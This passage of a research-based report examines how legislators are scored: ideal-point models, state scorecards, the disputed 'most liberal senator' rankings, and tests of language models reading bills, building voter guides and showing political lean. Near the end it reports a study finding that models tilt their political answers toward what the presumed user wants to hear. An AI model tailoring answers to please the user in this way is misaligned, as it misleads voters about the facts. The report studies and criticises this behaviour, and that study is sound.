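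How much this distortion matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Deference, Extremism, and Interest Group Ratings* re-examined Snyder's model and found that the distortion does not always occur and creates only a small bias on average. That paper studied whether congressional committees are more extreme than the chamber as a whole, and its finding is little help to a voter choosing between two candidates who both have 100%. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) proposed a correction that accounts for the dividing points, which brought ratings closer to legislators' true preferences in simulations.

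### Comparing one year with another

A legislator who scores 80 one year and 65 the next may have changed, or the votes may have been harder. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, treat this like inflation. A dollar in 1950 and a dollar in 1990 bought different amounts, so economists convert both to a common price level. Scores need a similar conversion because the scale can both shift and stretch:

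published score = a + b × score on a common scale

Here a is the shift for that year and chamber, and b is the stretch. If a is 10 and b is 0.5, a member who would score 80 on the common scale gets a published score of 50. To convert back, a researcher subtracts 10 and divides by 0.5.

The scores of members who serve for many years make it possible to estimate a and b. If nearly all of these scores drop 15 points in the same year, it is more likely that the votes were harder than that the members all changed their views. But members do sometimes change their positions together, for example after a war begins, and the correction would then remove part of a real change.

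Groseclose and colleagues applied this adjustment to ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. In the adjusted scores, the average member of Congress moved strongly to the left between 1947 and 1994, then back to the right. They also reran two earlier studies and found that using adjusted scores could greatly change the conclusions.

Publishers seldom make such a correction. Club for Growth warns readers not to compare House and Senate scores because the chambers took different votes, yet its lifetime score is a simple average of yearly scores, which are also based on different votes. In Idaho, House Republicans averaged 59.5% on the Freedom Index at the end of the 2024 session and 75.4% early in the next session. Gem State Chronicle's *On Legislative Scorecards* suggests that the average rose because the legislature was more conservative and because a new question about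 family values would raise many ratings. The later average also covered only 15 bills. The two averages alone don't show how much the legislators themselves had changed.

An AI publisher can apply the same rubric and model to several past sessions at little cost, which human groups mostly cannot do. This keeps the standard of judgement fixed, but the bills would differ, so scores would still need the adjustment for shift and stretch.

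### Ideal points

Political scientists often avoid choosing votes by using nearly all of them. The usual method estimates an ideal point for each legislator, and Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out a widely used version. In its simplest form:

probability of a yes vote = F(b × x − a)

The legislator's position is x, and F converts any number into a probability. For each bill, b measures how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the scale and in which direction, and a determines where the division falls. A computer searches for the values that best explain the actual votes, without using the text of the bills.

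The method also produces a range of plausible positions for each legislator. The Texas Tribune publishes such a ranking of the Texas House by the political scientist Mark Jones. He used 2,666 votes from the 2025 session and left out those where fewer than 2.5% of those voting were on the losing side. Every Republican was clearly to the right of every Democrat. Even with that many votes, Jones could not separate Ryan Guillen, whom he ranked as the least conservative Republican, from 10 of the other 86 Republicans.

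Ideal points describe legislators relative to each other and use no information about voters. If every legislator had cast the opposite vote on every bill, the same people would still have voted together, so the estimated positions would not change (only the signs of a and b would). But a legislator who had agreed with the district 70% of the time would instead have agreed 30% of the time. Ideal points therefore cannot measure fidelity to voters, though they can help to check a scorecard or show how uncertain a legislator's place in the chamber is.

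The standard method also assumes that people who vote alike want similar things. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, examined a vote in early 2019 on a bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it had no money for a border wall. Some left-wing Democrats also opposed it, because it didn't do enough to cut funding for border detention. When far-left members repeatedly vote with Republicans, the standard method moves them towards the middle. It rated the four Democrats known as the Squad, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as moderates.

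Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used a model in which the chance of a yes vote can peak at one point on the left–right scale and fall on both sides of it. Using 846 votes from the 2019–20 House, the model placed the Squad at the far left, consistent with their politics. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimated that nearly 17% of that House's roll calls drew opposition from both ends. In other recent Congresses, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

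Simple agreement scores have the same problem. If voters wanted a bill rejected because it was too harsh on migrants, a legislator who rejected it as too lenient still gets full credit. If voters favoured the bill as an improvement, a legislator who voted no to hold out for a bigger improvement loses as many points as one who wanted no bill at all. A language model could use floor speeches to tell these cases apart, but it would then rely on politicians' own accounts of their motives.

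### The "most liberal senator"

In February 2004, National Journal rated John Kerry, soon to be the Democratic presidential nominee, the most liberal senator of 2003. He had voted on only 25 of the 62 votes used for the rating and missed the other 37, mostly because he was campaigning. Newspapers reported the ranking, and a journalist asked Kerry about it in a televised debate. He called it "laughable" and objected that he had voted on only 37 of the 62, which understated his case because he had confused the number of votes he cast with the number he missed.

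Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, reanalysed the same votes with margins of error. Kerry was still the most likely to rank first, but the probability was only 30% according to the paper's summary, or 38% according to its analysis. Two other Democrats, Paul Sarbanes and Jack Reed, had chances of 28% and 24%. Kerry could plausibly have ranked as low as 20th.

The votes Kerry did attend were not typical either. He rearranged a campaign trip in May 2003 to vote against President Bush's tax cut, the sort of vote on which party loyalty is strongest. Clinton and colleagues also analyzed 498 contested votes from the previous Congress, of which Kerry had missed only 15. He ranked 16th most liberal on those votes, with a range from 10th to 20th, and had almost no chance of being first. Both analyses fairly placed him among the most liberal fifth of the Senate, but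 the data were not precise enough to support the headline.

People later had the same argument about Kamala Harris. GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress, ranked her the most liberal senator of 2019 based on the bills senators cosponsored, not how they voted. GovTrack's *2019 Report Cards* warned that the scores had no margin of error and fluctuated a lot because the data were limited. The Washington Times (2020) reported a ranking based on votes that placed Harris as the second most liberal over four years, behind Elizabeth Warren.

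GovTrack's founder, Joshua Tauberer, said in Mock's *Was Kamala Harris Ranked The Most Liberal Senator By GovTrack?* (2024) that the site had stopped producing single-year report cards several years earlier because one year was too short to give a reliable picture. But according to Fox News' *Webpage Rated Kamala Harris Most Liberal Senator 2019 Suddenly Disappears*, the 2019 page stayed up until some time between 10 and 23 July 2024, around when Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democrats' candidate. Elon Musk then shared a summary that the AI assistant Grok had compiled from posts on his social network, X. The summary said that GovTrack had deleted only Harris's card, but Lead Stories' *GovTrack Did Not Delete Only Kamala Harris 2019 Report Card* (2024) found that GovTrack had removed all the 2019 cards.

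GovTrack had a sound statistical reason for withdrawing the score, but the timing made it look like a favour to one candidate. A publisher that decides a score is unreliable should withdraw or correct it straight away, before an election gives anyone a motive to complain. Publishing a range from the start, such as "between 1st and 20th", would help more, because a range is less effective in an attack advert.

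### How Idaho's scorecards compare

Oren mapped who votes with whom in the Idaho House using 174 contested votes from the 2025 session, after removing the names, parties and bill titles. A standard statistical technique reduced the votes to two factors, which accounted for just over 55% of the variation. The table shows the error, in points, of his predictions from the map for each scorecard.

| Scorecard | Half of the errors fell within | All errors fell within |
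|---|---|---|
| Freedom Index (Idaho Freedom Foundation) | −1.8 to +1.8 | −7.5 to +5.2 |
| State platform ratings (Institute for Legislative Analysis) | −2 to +1.5 | −7.6 to +9.3 |
| Idaho Association of Commerce and Industry | −6.4 to +5.2 | −28.4 to +28.3 |
| Idaho Children are Primary | −7.3 to +8.8 | −33.6 to +28 |
| John Birch Society | −4.7 to +9.2 | −45.6 to +37.2 |

Oren declared the Idaho Freedom Foundation the winner. He is a contributor to the foundation, and it supplied the voting data for his map, so his verdict warrants some caution. The numbers look plausible, but they don't show that the Freedom Index is the best scorecard. The index rates hundreds of bills, so it was likely to fit a map made from nearly every contested vote. The business association and the children's group rate far fewer, and their larger errors are roughly what small samples would produce. A group that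 cares only about children's policy may also have good reason to rank legislators differently from the general pattern.

The comparison is more useful for showing what a single score leaves out. Representative Josh Tanner scored 88.1% on the state platform ratings and 81.6% on the Freedom Index, but 54.5% on the foundation's separate Spending Index. Oren also tried to rebuild his map from the scorecards alone but couldn't. Even several scorecards combined showed little more than how partisan each legislator was.

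### How the matching formula changes the winner

With yes-or-no votes, a legislator either agrees with the voter or doesn't. Voting advice applications usually allow answers such as "strongly agree" or "neutral", so their designers have to decide how to add up disagreements of different sizes. Suppose a voter and three parties answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Party | Distance from the voter on each question | Exact matches | Total distance | Straight-line distance |
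|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |

Party A is closest if the application counts exact matches, and Party B is closest if it adds up the distances. Party C is closest by straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so one large disagreement counts more than several small ones. All three methods are reasonable.

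Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, used different formulas to recalculate matches from the real answers of people who had used StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting advice application. Most users would have received different advice under another formula.

Scores based only on votes avoid this problem, because every disagreement is the same size and all three formulas rank politicians in the same order. The problem recurs when a language model grades positions by degree, as an assistant might for a challenger who has never held office. If the assistant has no stated formula, it may also combine the grades differently from one conversation to the next.

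### What no roll call shows

The speaker of the Texas House strongly influences which bills reach a vote but by custom rarely votes. The Sierra Club gave Dade Phelan, the speaker in 2023, no score. End Citizens United doesn't grade the top Democratic leaders in Congress either. Club for Growth admits that its study can't account for committee work, arguments in party meetings or effectiveness as a leader.

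The Sierra Club tried to include some of this in Texas by adjusting its scores by hand. It took five points from Brooks Landgraf, a committee chair, because a bill on plastic pollution never got a hearing. Todd Hunter, who chaired another committee, gained seven points overall, mostly for blocking a bill the group opposed. Vikki Goodwin had a perfect voting record and ended up with 106%. These adjustments reward work that doesn't show up in votes, but the group gave no formula to explain why blocking a bill is worth five points and writing one is usually worth one. The adjustments were also smaller than the effect of the absence rule, which moved Thompson's score by 18 points.

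Negotiation is especially hard to score. In Wyoming, Bear kept his perfect rating even though he eventually approved a budget with many of the governor's recommendations in it, which he described as a concession to the Senate. In Idaho, according to Gem State Chronicle, the House once rejected a Medicaid budget, and the budget committee then proposed a version that cost $150 million less. The Idaho Freedom Foundation rated both versions −4, so a legislator who helped force the cut by voting against the first version lost points for supporting the cheaper one.

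Sometimes the official record is misleading. It showed John Bryant, a Texas Democrat, voting for a bill the Sierra Club opposed, although he had voted against it at an earlier stage and did so again on the final version. After talking to him, the group accepted that the vote was a mistake and changed his score to 100%. A model that used only the mistaken vote would have given him a lower score.

Language models could recover some of what is missing. They can read more committee minutes, hearing transcripts and successive drafts of bills than any advocacy group could pay people to read, and list the bills that died without a hearing. But many legislatures pass amendments by voice vote, with no record of how each member voted, and much of the bargaining happens in private conversations that rarely leave any text for a model to read. During Wyoming's 2026 budget debates, Representative Rob Geringer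 complained that the appropriations committee kept pausing its work for discussions outside public view.

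## How accurately language models interpret bills and voting records

A model that scores politicians may have to place them on a political scale, decide whether a yes vote on a bill serves a stated position, or find the right facts about the right person. A model can be good at one of these tasks without being good at the others. Political scientists have mostly tested how well models place politicians on scales, but a scorecard depends far more on interpreting bills, and an assistant that searches the web depends heavily on finding facts.

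### Placing politicians on a scale

One of the first tests came from Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. They used GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to rank the U.S. senators of 2019 and 2020. They gave the model two senators' names, parties and states and asked which of the two was more conservative. They did this for all 5,151 possible pairs, because the model often gave partial or inconsistent lists when asked to rank everyone at once. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then turned the answers into positions:

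probability that the model picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(y − x))

Here x is A's position, y is B's, and exp is the exponential function. If A and B have the same position, the model should pick each half the time. If A is two units further right, the model should pick A 88% of the time. A computer finds the positions that best fit all the answers.

The results correlated at 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, the most widely used set of ideal points for Congress. The correlation was weaker within each party, at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

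The figures within each party better measure how well a model knows individual senators. In a hypothetical chamber split equally between the parties, Democrats average −1 on some scale, Republicans average +1, and the standard deviation inside each party is 0.3. A program that knew only each senator's party, and gave every Democrat −1 and every Republican +1, would still correlate with the true positions at about 0.96. So a correlation of 0.967 across the whole Senate doesn't demonstrate much knowledge of individual senators. In a primary, both candidates belong to the same party, so only knowledge of the individuals can distinguish them.

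A Swiss test of a newer model, GPT-5 (2025), found the same weakness. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked it to place 225 members of the lower house on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). They gave it each member's name, party and bloc. Its ranking was close to one based on 1,000 votes, with a correlation of 0.94, but its placements were off by 0.75 points on average. Assigning every member their party's average position gave an average error of only 0.30. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because the party averages come from the same scores it had to predict. Still, the model was supposed to add knowledge of individuals, and it was less accurate than treating everyone in a party as the same.

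Giving GPT-5 members' committees and cantons cut its error slightly, to 0.72. Adding three worked examples reduced the error further, to 0.58. Its errors were largest for Social Democrats, whom it tended to place too far right. One Social Democrat scored 9.0 based on votes, but the model gave a score of 6.5.

Other researchers give the model political texts instead of a politician's name. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) had GPT-4 and several other models rate tweets from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The prompt identified the author only as a member of Congress. They estimated each senator's position by averaging the ratings of 100 of the senator's tweets. The models rated British manifestos and European Parliament speeches sentence by sentence in a similar way. The best models' estimates correlated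 above 0.90 with benchmarks from votes, experts and paid raters. On single tweets, they were about as accurate as the average of four people's ratings. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with the most expensive model and £1,626 with people.

*Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) covers 235 whole manifestos in 21 languages. Three models each wrote a short English summary of a manifesto's statements on one issue, then used it to place the party on a seven-point scale with every point defined in writing. The averages of the models' answers correlated highly with country specialists' ratings on six issues. Skipping the summaries made the results substantially worse.

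In *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023), the model has the narrower task of judging whether a specific claim about each text is true, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans". A statistical model then uses how many claims the model judged true to estimate ideal points, which for Congress closely matched DW-NOMINATE. The researcher decides in advance which opinions to measure, whereas older word-counting software could treat "y'all" as a sign of hostility to Joe Biden because Southerners use it more often.

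These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so they are mainly of historical interest. Current models probably read short political texts at least as well. But the experiments produced only positions on a scale, which, like ideal points, can't measure how faithful a politician is to voters.

### Reading the record or recalling a reputation

When a prompt names a politician, the model can answer from what people have written about that politician. Much of GPT-3.5's ranking of senators seems to be based on such writing. It ranked Mitch McConnell as the 2nd most conservative senator and Chuck Grassley as the 8th, but their votes place them 38th and 48th. Wu and colleagues link the largest gaps between the two rankings to senators' public stances on Donald Trump and his nominees. After they accounted for other measures of ideology, GPT-3.5's ranking correlated at 0.62 with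 political activists' opinions of the senators and at 0.44 with the senators' votes.

Reputation can be a better guide to ideology than voting records. GPT-3.5 placed Bernie Sanders at the far left, as activists did, while DW-NOMINATE, which uses voting records, placed him closer to the centre, much as standard ideal points did with the Squad. The model's rankings also seemed to reflect politicians' positions on particular issues. When asked about gun control instead of general ideology, it placed Sanders in the middle of the Democrats. Its gun control ranking also predicted votes on a 2022 gun law, which Congress passed after the model's training data ended.

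A politician's reputation is a poor basis for an accountability score, even if it usually matches their votes. Voters need a score most when the two differ, and a model that relies on reputation will miss the difference.

One way to check a model's ratings of politicians is to compare the ratings it gives based on their names with those it gives based on their own words. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and U.S. senators. For Democrats, the ratings by name closely matched the model's ratings of their tweets. For Republicans, they matched only after the researchers told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a number.

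Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested more directly whether models' answers follow the evidence they are given. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and supplied the parties' own explanations from voting advice applications. In one version, they replaced a party's explanation, without telling the models, with that of an ideologically distant party that took the opposite side. The models' scores for faithfulness, impartiality and appropriate confidence stayed within one percentage point of those in the normal version. The models mostly reported the text they were given, even when it contradicted what they had probably learned about the party.

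Without the explanation, GPT-5.4 consistently declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

Those were national parties with years of press coverage. A first-term state legislator may appear in the training data only in a few local news stories, or not at all. Without a voting record in the prompt, a model has little information about such a person except the party label. If the prompt includes the record, obscurity may even help, because the legislator has no reputation that could bias the model's reading of it.

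Models don't always interpret evidence about lesser-known parties more accurately. Peters and colleagues found that when the evidence about a newer party was contradictory, as for Germany's BSW or the Dutch BBB, models typically merged the conflicting statements into one position instead of pointing out the conflict. The researchers suggest that knowing a party well may help a model notice when something doesn't fit. With well-known politicians, a different risk is that the model relies on outdated positions, because politicians can change their minds after its training data ends.

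A publisher can avoid most of these problems by giving the model the votes and bill texts, removing the politician's name, and telling it to leave the answer blank when the votes and texts don't settle the question. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate by name has these protections only if the product includes them.

### Whether a yes vote serves a position

Published tests that compare a model's ratings of bills with experts' ratings are hard to find. This is a serious gap because AI scorecards depend on the model's ratings. The nearest studies measure something else. *LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025), for example, used GPT-4 to pick out bills about transport, which requires identifying a bill's subject but not working out whom it helps.

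*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of 1,221 floor votes in Congress, told them to pretend to be members of the House, and asked how they would vote. The models' votes spread across nearly the whole range between the two parties. The study tested whether models would support a bill, but a scorer needs to know whether the bill serves a particular platform. If a model does not separate the two questions, its ratings will partly reflect its own leanings, and switching to another model could change a legislator's score.

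Models' success with tweets and manifestos is only modest evidence that they can interpret bills. Politicians write tweets to make their positions clear, whereas a bill changes the law, often by amending an earlier one. Suppose a bill's main sentence replaces "30 days" with "60 days" in section 12 of an existing act. The change might give tenants longer to contest an eviction or let landlords keep deposits for longer. A model given only the bill can't determine which and has to guess from the title.

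To score a vote correctly, a model has to interpret the motion as well as the bill. A yes vote on a motion to table a bill is usually a vote to kill it, so a model that interprets the bill correctly can still mistake its opponents for supporters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* left out procedural and committee votes because giving the models enough context for them was too difficult.

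The experiment by Peters and colleagues suggests that even recent models will have trouble with bills that serve one part of a platform and violate another, or whose effects depend on rules that an agency has yet to write. In the German test, the models' average mark was 97% with clear evidence, 85% when the researchers made the evidence vague, and 80% when they added a contradictory passage. With vague evidence, the models captured the party's position correctly in 81% of cases and avoided adding unsupported claims in 76%, but made the limits of the evidence clear in only 61%.

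These marks came from other AI models, with no human check, and they concern party positions instead of legislation, so they are not an error rate for bills. But a scorer should still expect the most mistakes on ambiguous bills, and many of those mistakes to be worded confidently.

Methods for reading political texts could help with scoring bills. A scorer could follow Benoit and colleagues and have the model summarise each bill in plain English before rating it, then publish the summary so that readers can spot a misreading. The scorer could also follow Burnham and ask the model to judge a precise claim, such as "This bill lowers the income tax", instead of whether the bill is "conservative". The prompt should also include the law being amended and the exact motion legislators voted on.

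### What misread bills do to a score

Suppose a legislator truly agrees with the yardstick on a share a of the votes, and the model reads a share e of the bills backwards. Suppose also that the misreadings are random, so they have nothing to do with how the legislator voted. The measured score then has two parts. The first is votes of agreement on correctly read bills, a × (1 − e). The second is votes of disagreement that look like agreement because the model misread the bill, (1 − a) × e. Adding them gives, on average:

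measured agreement = a + e × (1 − 2a)

| True score | Measured score, 5% misread | 10% misread | 20% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86 | 82 | 74 |
| 70 | 68 | 66 | 62 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 32 | 34 | 38 |
| 10 | 14 | 18 | 26 |

Random errors pull every score towards 50 and multiply the gap between any two legislators by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of bills misread. With 10% of bills misread, a true gap of 80 points becomes 64. The order stays the same on average, so a ranking suffers less than the scores. But a group that endorses only legislators above 85 would turn away someone whose true score is 90.

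A single session will also differ from these averages by luck. With a true score of 90, a 10% error rate and 100 bills, the measured score will usually fall within 6 points of 82. With 400 bills it will usually fall within 3. Reading more bills reduces this variation but does nothing about the pull towards 50. For that, a publisher who knows the error rate can reverse the formula:

a = (measured agreement − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

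Putting in 0.82 and an error rate of 0.10 gives back 0.90.

None of this works if the model's errors depend on who sponsored the bill. In a hypothetical session with 100 bills, a party's moderate faction sponsors ten. All ten serve the party's platform, but the model classifies them as violating it because of the sponsors' reputation. A moderate legislator voted for all ten, and a hardliner voted against all ten. On the other 90 bills, each voted with the platform 63 times.

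| | Moderate | Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 73 | 63 |
| Average score if 10% of bills are misread at random | 68 | 60 |
| Score if the moderates' ten bills are misread | 63 | 73 |

The model misreads a tenth of the bills in both cases, but the errors about sponsors put the wrong legislator ahead, so a publisher could truthfully report "90% accuracy" with the ranking reversed. Reading more bills won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake, and the correction formula doesn't apply.

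*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that a model labelling political statements will use party names as a cue, as human coders do. Sponsors' names may similarly bias how a model interprets a bill. Deleting the names first is an easy precaution, but the model may still recognise a famous bill or find its sponsors through a web search. A publisher should therefore also report error rates separately for each party's and each faction's bills.

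### When several models must agree

Using several models removes errors that the models make independently. If three models each misread 10% of bills and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will misread only one bill in a thousand. They will all be right on about 73% of bills and disagree on the other 27%. If the scorer counts only bills on which the models agree, as the AI scorecard in Idaho does, the error rate among those bills falls from 10% to about 0.14%.

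That calculation fails if some bills mislead every model. Suppose all three models misread the same six bills in every hundred, because those bills have deceptive titles or depend on a law that none of the models has seen, and each model misreads about four others on its own. Each model still has a 10% error rate, but when all three agree, they are wrong about 6.8% of the time, so the agreement rule removes less than a third of the error.

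Models are likely to share errors, because developers train them on much of the same public text and a misleading bill title misleads them in the same way. In the German test, for example, when the evidence contradicted itself, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed whichever passage came first, while Claude referred to both. A majority vote among the three would have adopted the error. This pattern didn't appear in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the language or the parties.

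Asking one model several times is an even weaker check, because the model may make the same mistake each time. It does show whether the answers are stable, and they aren't always. Peters and colleagues had three smaller models judge whether answers were impartial, and ran each one three times on the same material with settings meant to prevent variation. The runs disagreed on 1.3% of verdicts for the most consistent model and 9.2% for the least consistent. Such variation alone could change a legislator's score from one day to the next.

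Marking bills as neutral when models disagree, and leaving them out of the score, also gives too much weight to bills whose meaning is obvious, because models are more likely to agree on those. Suppose that 70 of 100 bills are obvious and 30 are subtle, and that the models agree on all the obvious bills but only ten of the subtle ones. A legislator who sides with the platform on 90% of the obvious bills and 40% of the subtle ones has a true score of 75, but scores about 84 on the 80 bills that remain.

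This rewards legislators who vote with the platform when a bill's effect is obvious and against it on technical bills, which constituents are least able to check themselves. Sending the disputed bills to human readers would fix the problem at a modest cost, since they would read 20 bills instead of 100. A publisher who can't afford that could at least say how many bills the models disagreed on and list them.

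### Comparing a model with expert readers

A blind test comparing how models and people who know the scoring criteria interpret bills is still missing, but it would not be difficult to run. Neither the people nor the model should see the sponsors' names, and the sample should include enough contested bills, because a model can do well on routine ones without much skill.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. If experts think that 90 bills out of 100 serve the platform, a model that approves every bill will agree with them 90% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

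kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the model that approves everything, the observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0. Kappa can become unstable when nearly all ratings are the same. Peters and colleagues had this problem with a related version of kappa and also reported a second measure.

Even a good test of a model's accuracy leaves some uncertainty. If a model misreads 20 of 200 sampled bills, its true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If the errors are random, a published score of 82 then corresponds to a true score between 86 and 94.

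A researcher could have a model answer the 14 questions that the Idaho Freedom Foundation's analysts use to rate bills, then compare the results with the foundation's ratings of the same bills. Because those ratings are published, the model might repeat the foundation's answers unless the researcher turned off web search and chose bills newer than the model's training data. The test would show whether a model can replace the analysts, but not whether the analysts read the bills correctly.

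Experts are also an imperfect standard. The Manifesto Project's trained coders have labelled more than three million sentences from party manifestos, which took decades and millions of dollars. Benoit and colleagues point out that nobody knows how reproducible the data are, because repeating the work would cost too much.

### Finding the right facts about the right person

An AI assistant answering a voter's question usually has to find the right politician and votes, while a publisher who starts from a legislature's official vote records already has both. Chatbots still make basic mistakes about elections.

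In the largest recent test, shortly before the 2026 midterms, two Washington Post journalists gave six popular chatbots addresses in every U.S. county and asked for a guide to all the races and candidates (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). They collected more than 3,000 guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. Only about 41% of all the guides named the correct district.

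Claude and Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave wrong districts least often, mainly because they usually didn't name one.

Some guides put real people in the wrong races. Claude listed two Wyoming politicians as candidates for the U.S. Senate, though one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction. For an address in Maryland's 4th district, AI Mode named the 5th and said its congressman, Steny Hoyer, had a Republican challenger, though Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

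Schaul and Duncan traced several errors to voter-guide websites that seemed to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district after citing a small site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". He later corrected the error. After the journalists contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information.

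Results were worse in another test, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). By this strict standard, a long answer with one wrong date counts as a failure even if its main point is right.

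The elections nonprofit States United found more progress in *AI and Elections*, which began with 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in the autumn of 2025. The news site CyberScoop reported that both tools' error rates had fallen to zero by the follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in primaries for governor, its lists were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

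None of these tests asked a chatbot to score a politician, so their error rates can't be applied directly to scores, but they do suggest where scores might go wrong. The difference between zero errors and 88.9% incomplete lists is especially relevant, because a score can be wrong even if every fact in it is true. If an assistant finds only 12 of a senator's 60 votes on a subject, and they are the 12 that made the news, the score is based on a small, unrepresentative sample, even though nobody intended that. The voter sees only the score, so the assistant should also report how many votes it found and how many it looked for.

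Tests can also be difficult to repeat because AI products change. Around 2 February 2026, during the States United study, Google's AI search began returning lists of links instead of written summaries, more often for election questions than for others.

Assistants could avoid many of these errors by looking up the address in an official database, then fetching votes by the legislator's official identification number instead of by name. Searching by name can confuse legislators who share a surname. The Senate has two Republicans called Scott, for example, and one website that rates senators on AI policy gives Rick Scott of Florida 80% and Tim Scott of South Carolina 30%.

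### Thirty-four senators at 80%

The website OpenPolicy AI measures senators against five AI principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to its *Our Scoring Formula*, each score draws on votes, sponsorships, committee actions and public statements, with links to the sources.

OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* gives exactly 80% to 34 of the 100 senators. They are 20 Republicans, 12 Democrats and both independents. Bernie Sanders has the same score as Tommy Tuberville, a conservative from Alabama, and a voter can't use the score to choose between any of the 34. The site also prints its confidence in each score, which is 44% or 45% for 21 of them. So many nearly identical results suggest that the site had little evidence about each senator. They may all have received credit for the same vote, for example, or the formula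 may start everyone from a similar value.

The broad principles probably make it harder to tell senators apart. Few senators would oppose the idea that AI should benefit all of humanity, so a general statement in favour of it reveals little about how a senator would vote on making AI companies liable for harm. More specific principles would separate senators better, but more senators would have no relevant evidence to score.

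Nine other senators all score 30%, including Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat. For eight of the nine, confidence is 26%, the lowest figure on the page. Confidence seems to reflect the amount of evidence. If it does, the site has given low scores to senators on whom it has almost no evidence. A reader who sees 30% will assume that Baldwin has worked against the principles. Leaving such senators unrated would be more accurate and would show readers that there is too little evidence to score them.

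## Whether language models score parties even-handedly

Most research on political bias in language models measures the opinions the models express. But a voter reading a score needs to know whether a politician from another party with the same record would have received the same score. A model that gives left-wing answers to a questionnaire might still count a Republican's votes correctly, and declining to give opinions doesn't guarantee that a model won't mark one party down.

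### Opinion questionnaires

Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 statements. It then places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test usually places language models on the left.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models' answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose, and their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in another way, reworded the statements or allowed open-ended replies. Users seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a multiple-choice form, so forced answers may be a poor guide to what users see.

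*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test, partly because earlier work found that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tested models on several wordings of the same survey questions. For most rewordings, the answers agreed with the original ones at a kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording changes a fair number of individual answers but doesn't seem to reverse the overall lean.

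A newer objection is that models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) covers 30,990 responses from six leading models, which leaned left when the prompt gave no information about the user. When the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican, their answers on one survey moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right, and all six models crossed the midpoint between the parties. Describing the user as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. When asked which answer an undescribed user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Some of the lean that questionnaires measure may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a user they presume is liberal.

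If an assistant's political answers depend on who is asking, its judgement of a senator's record may too. A conservative and a liberal who state the same position on a bill could then get different personal scores for the same senator. The publisher of a public index can at least keep any description of the reader out of the prompt.

Much of the lean seems to come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared three model families before and after this step. The raw versions mostly gave answers near the political centre, while the fine-tuned versions came out close to the average strong Democrat. A developer can therefore change a model's lean, deliberately or not, each time it releases a new version.

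### Simulated roll-call votes

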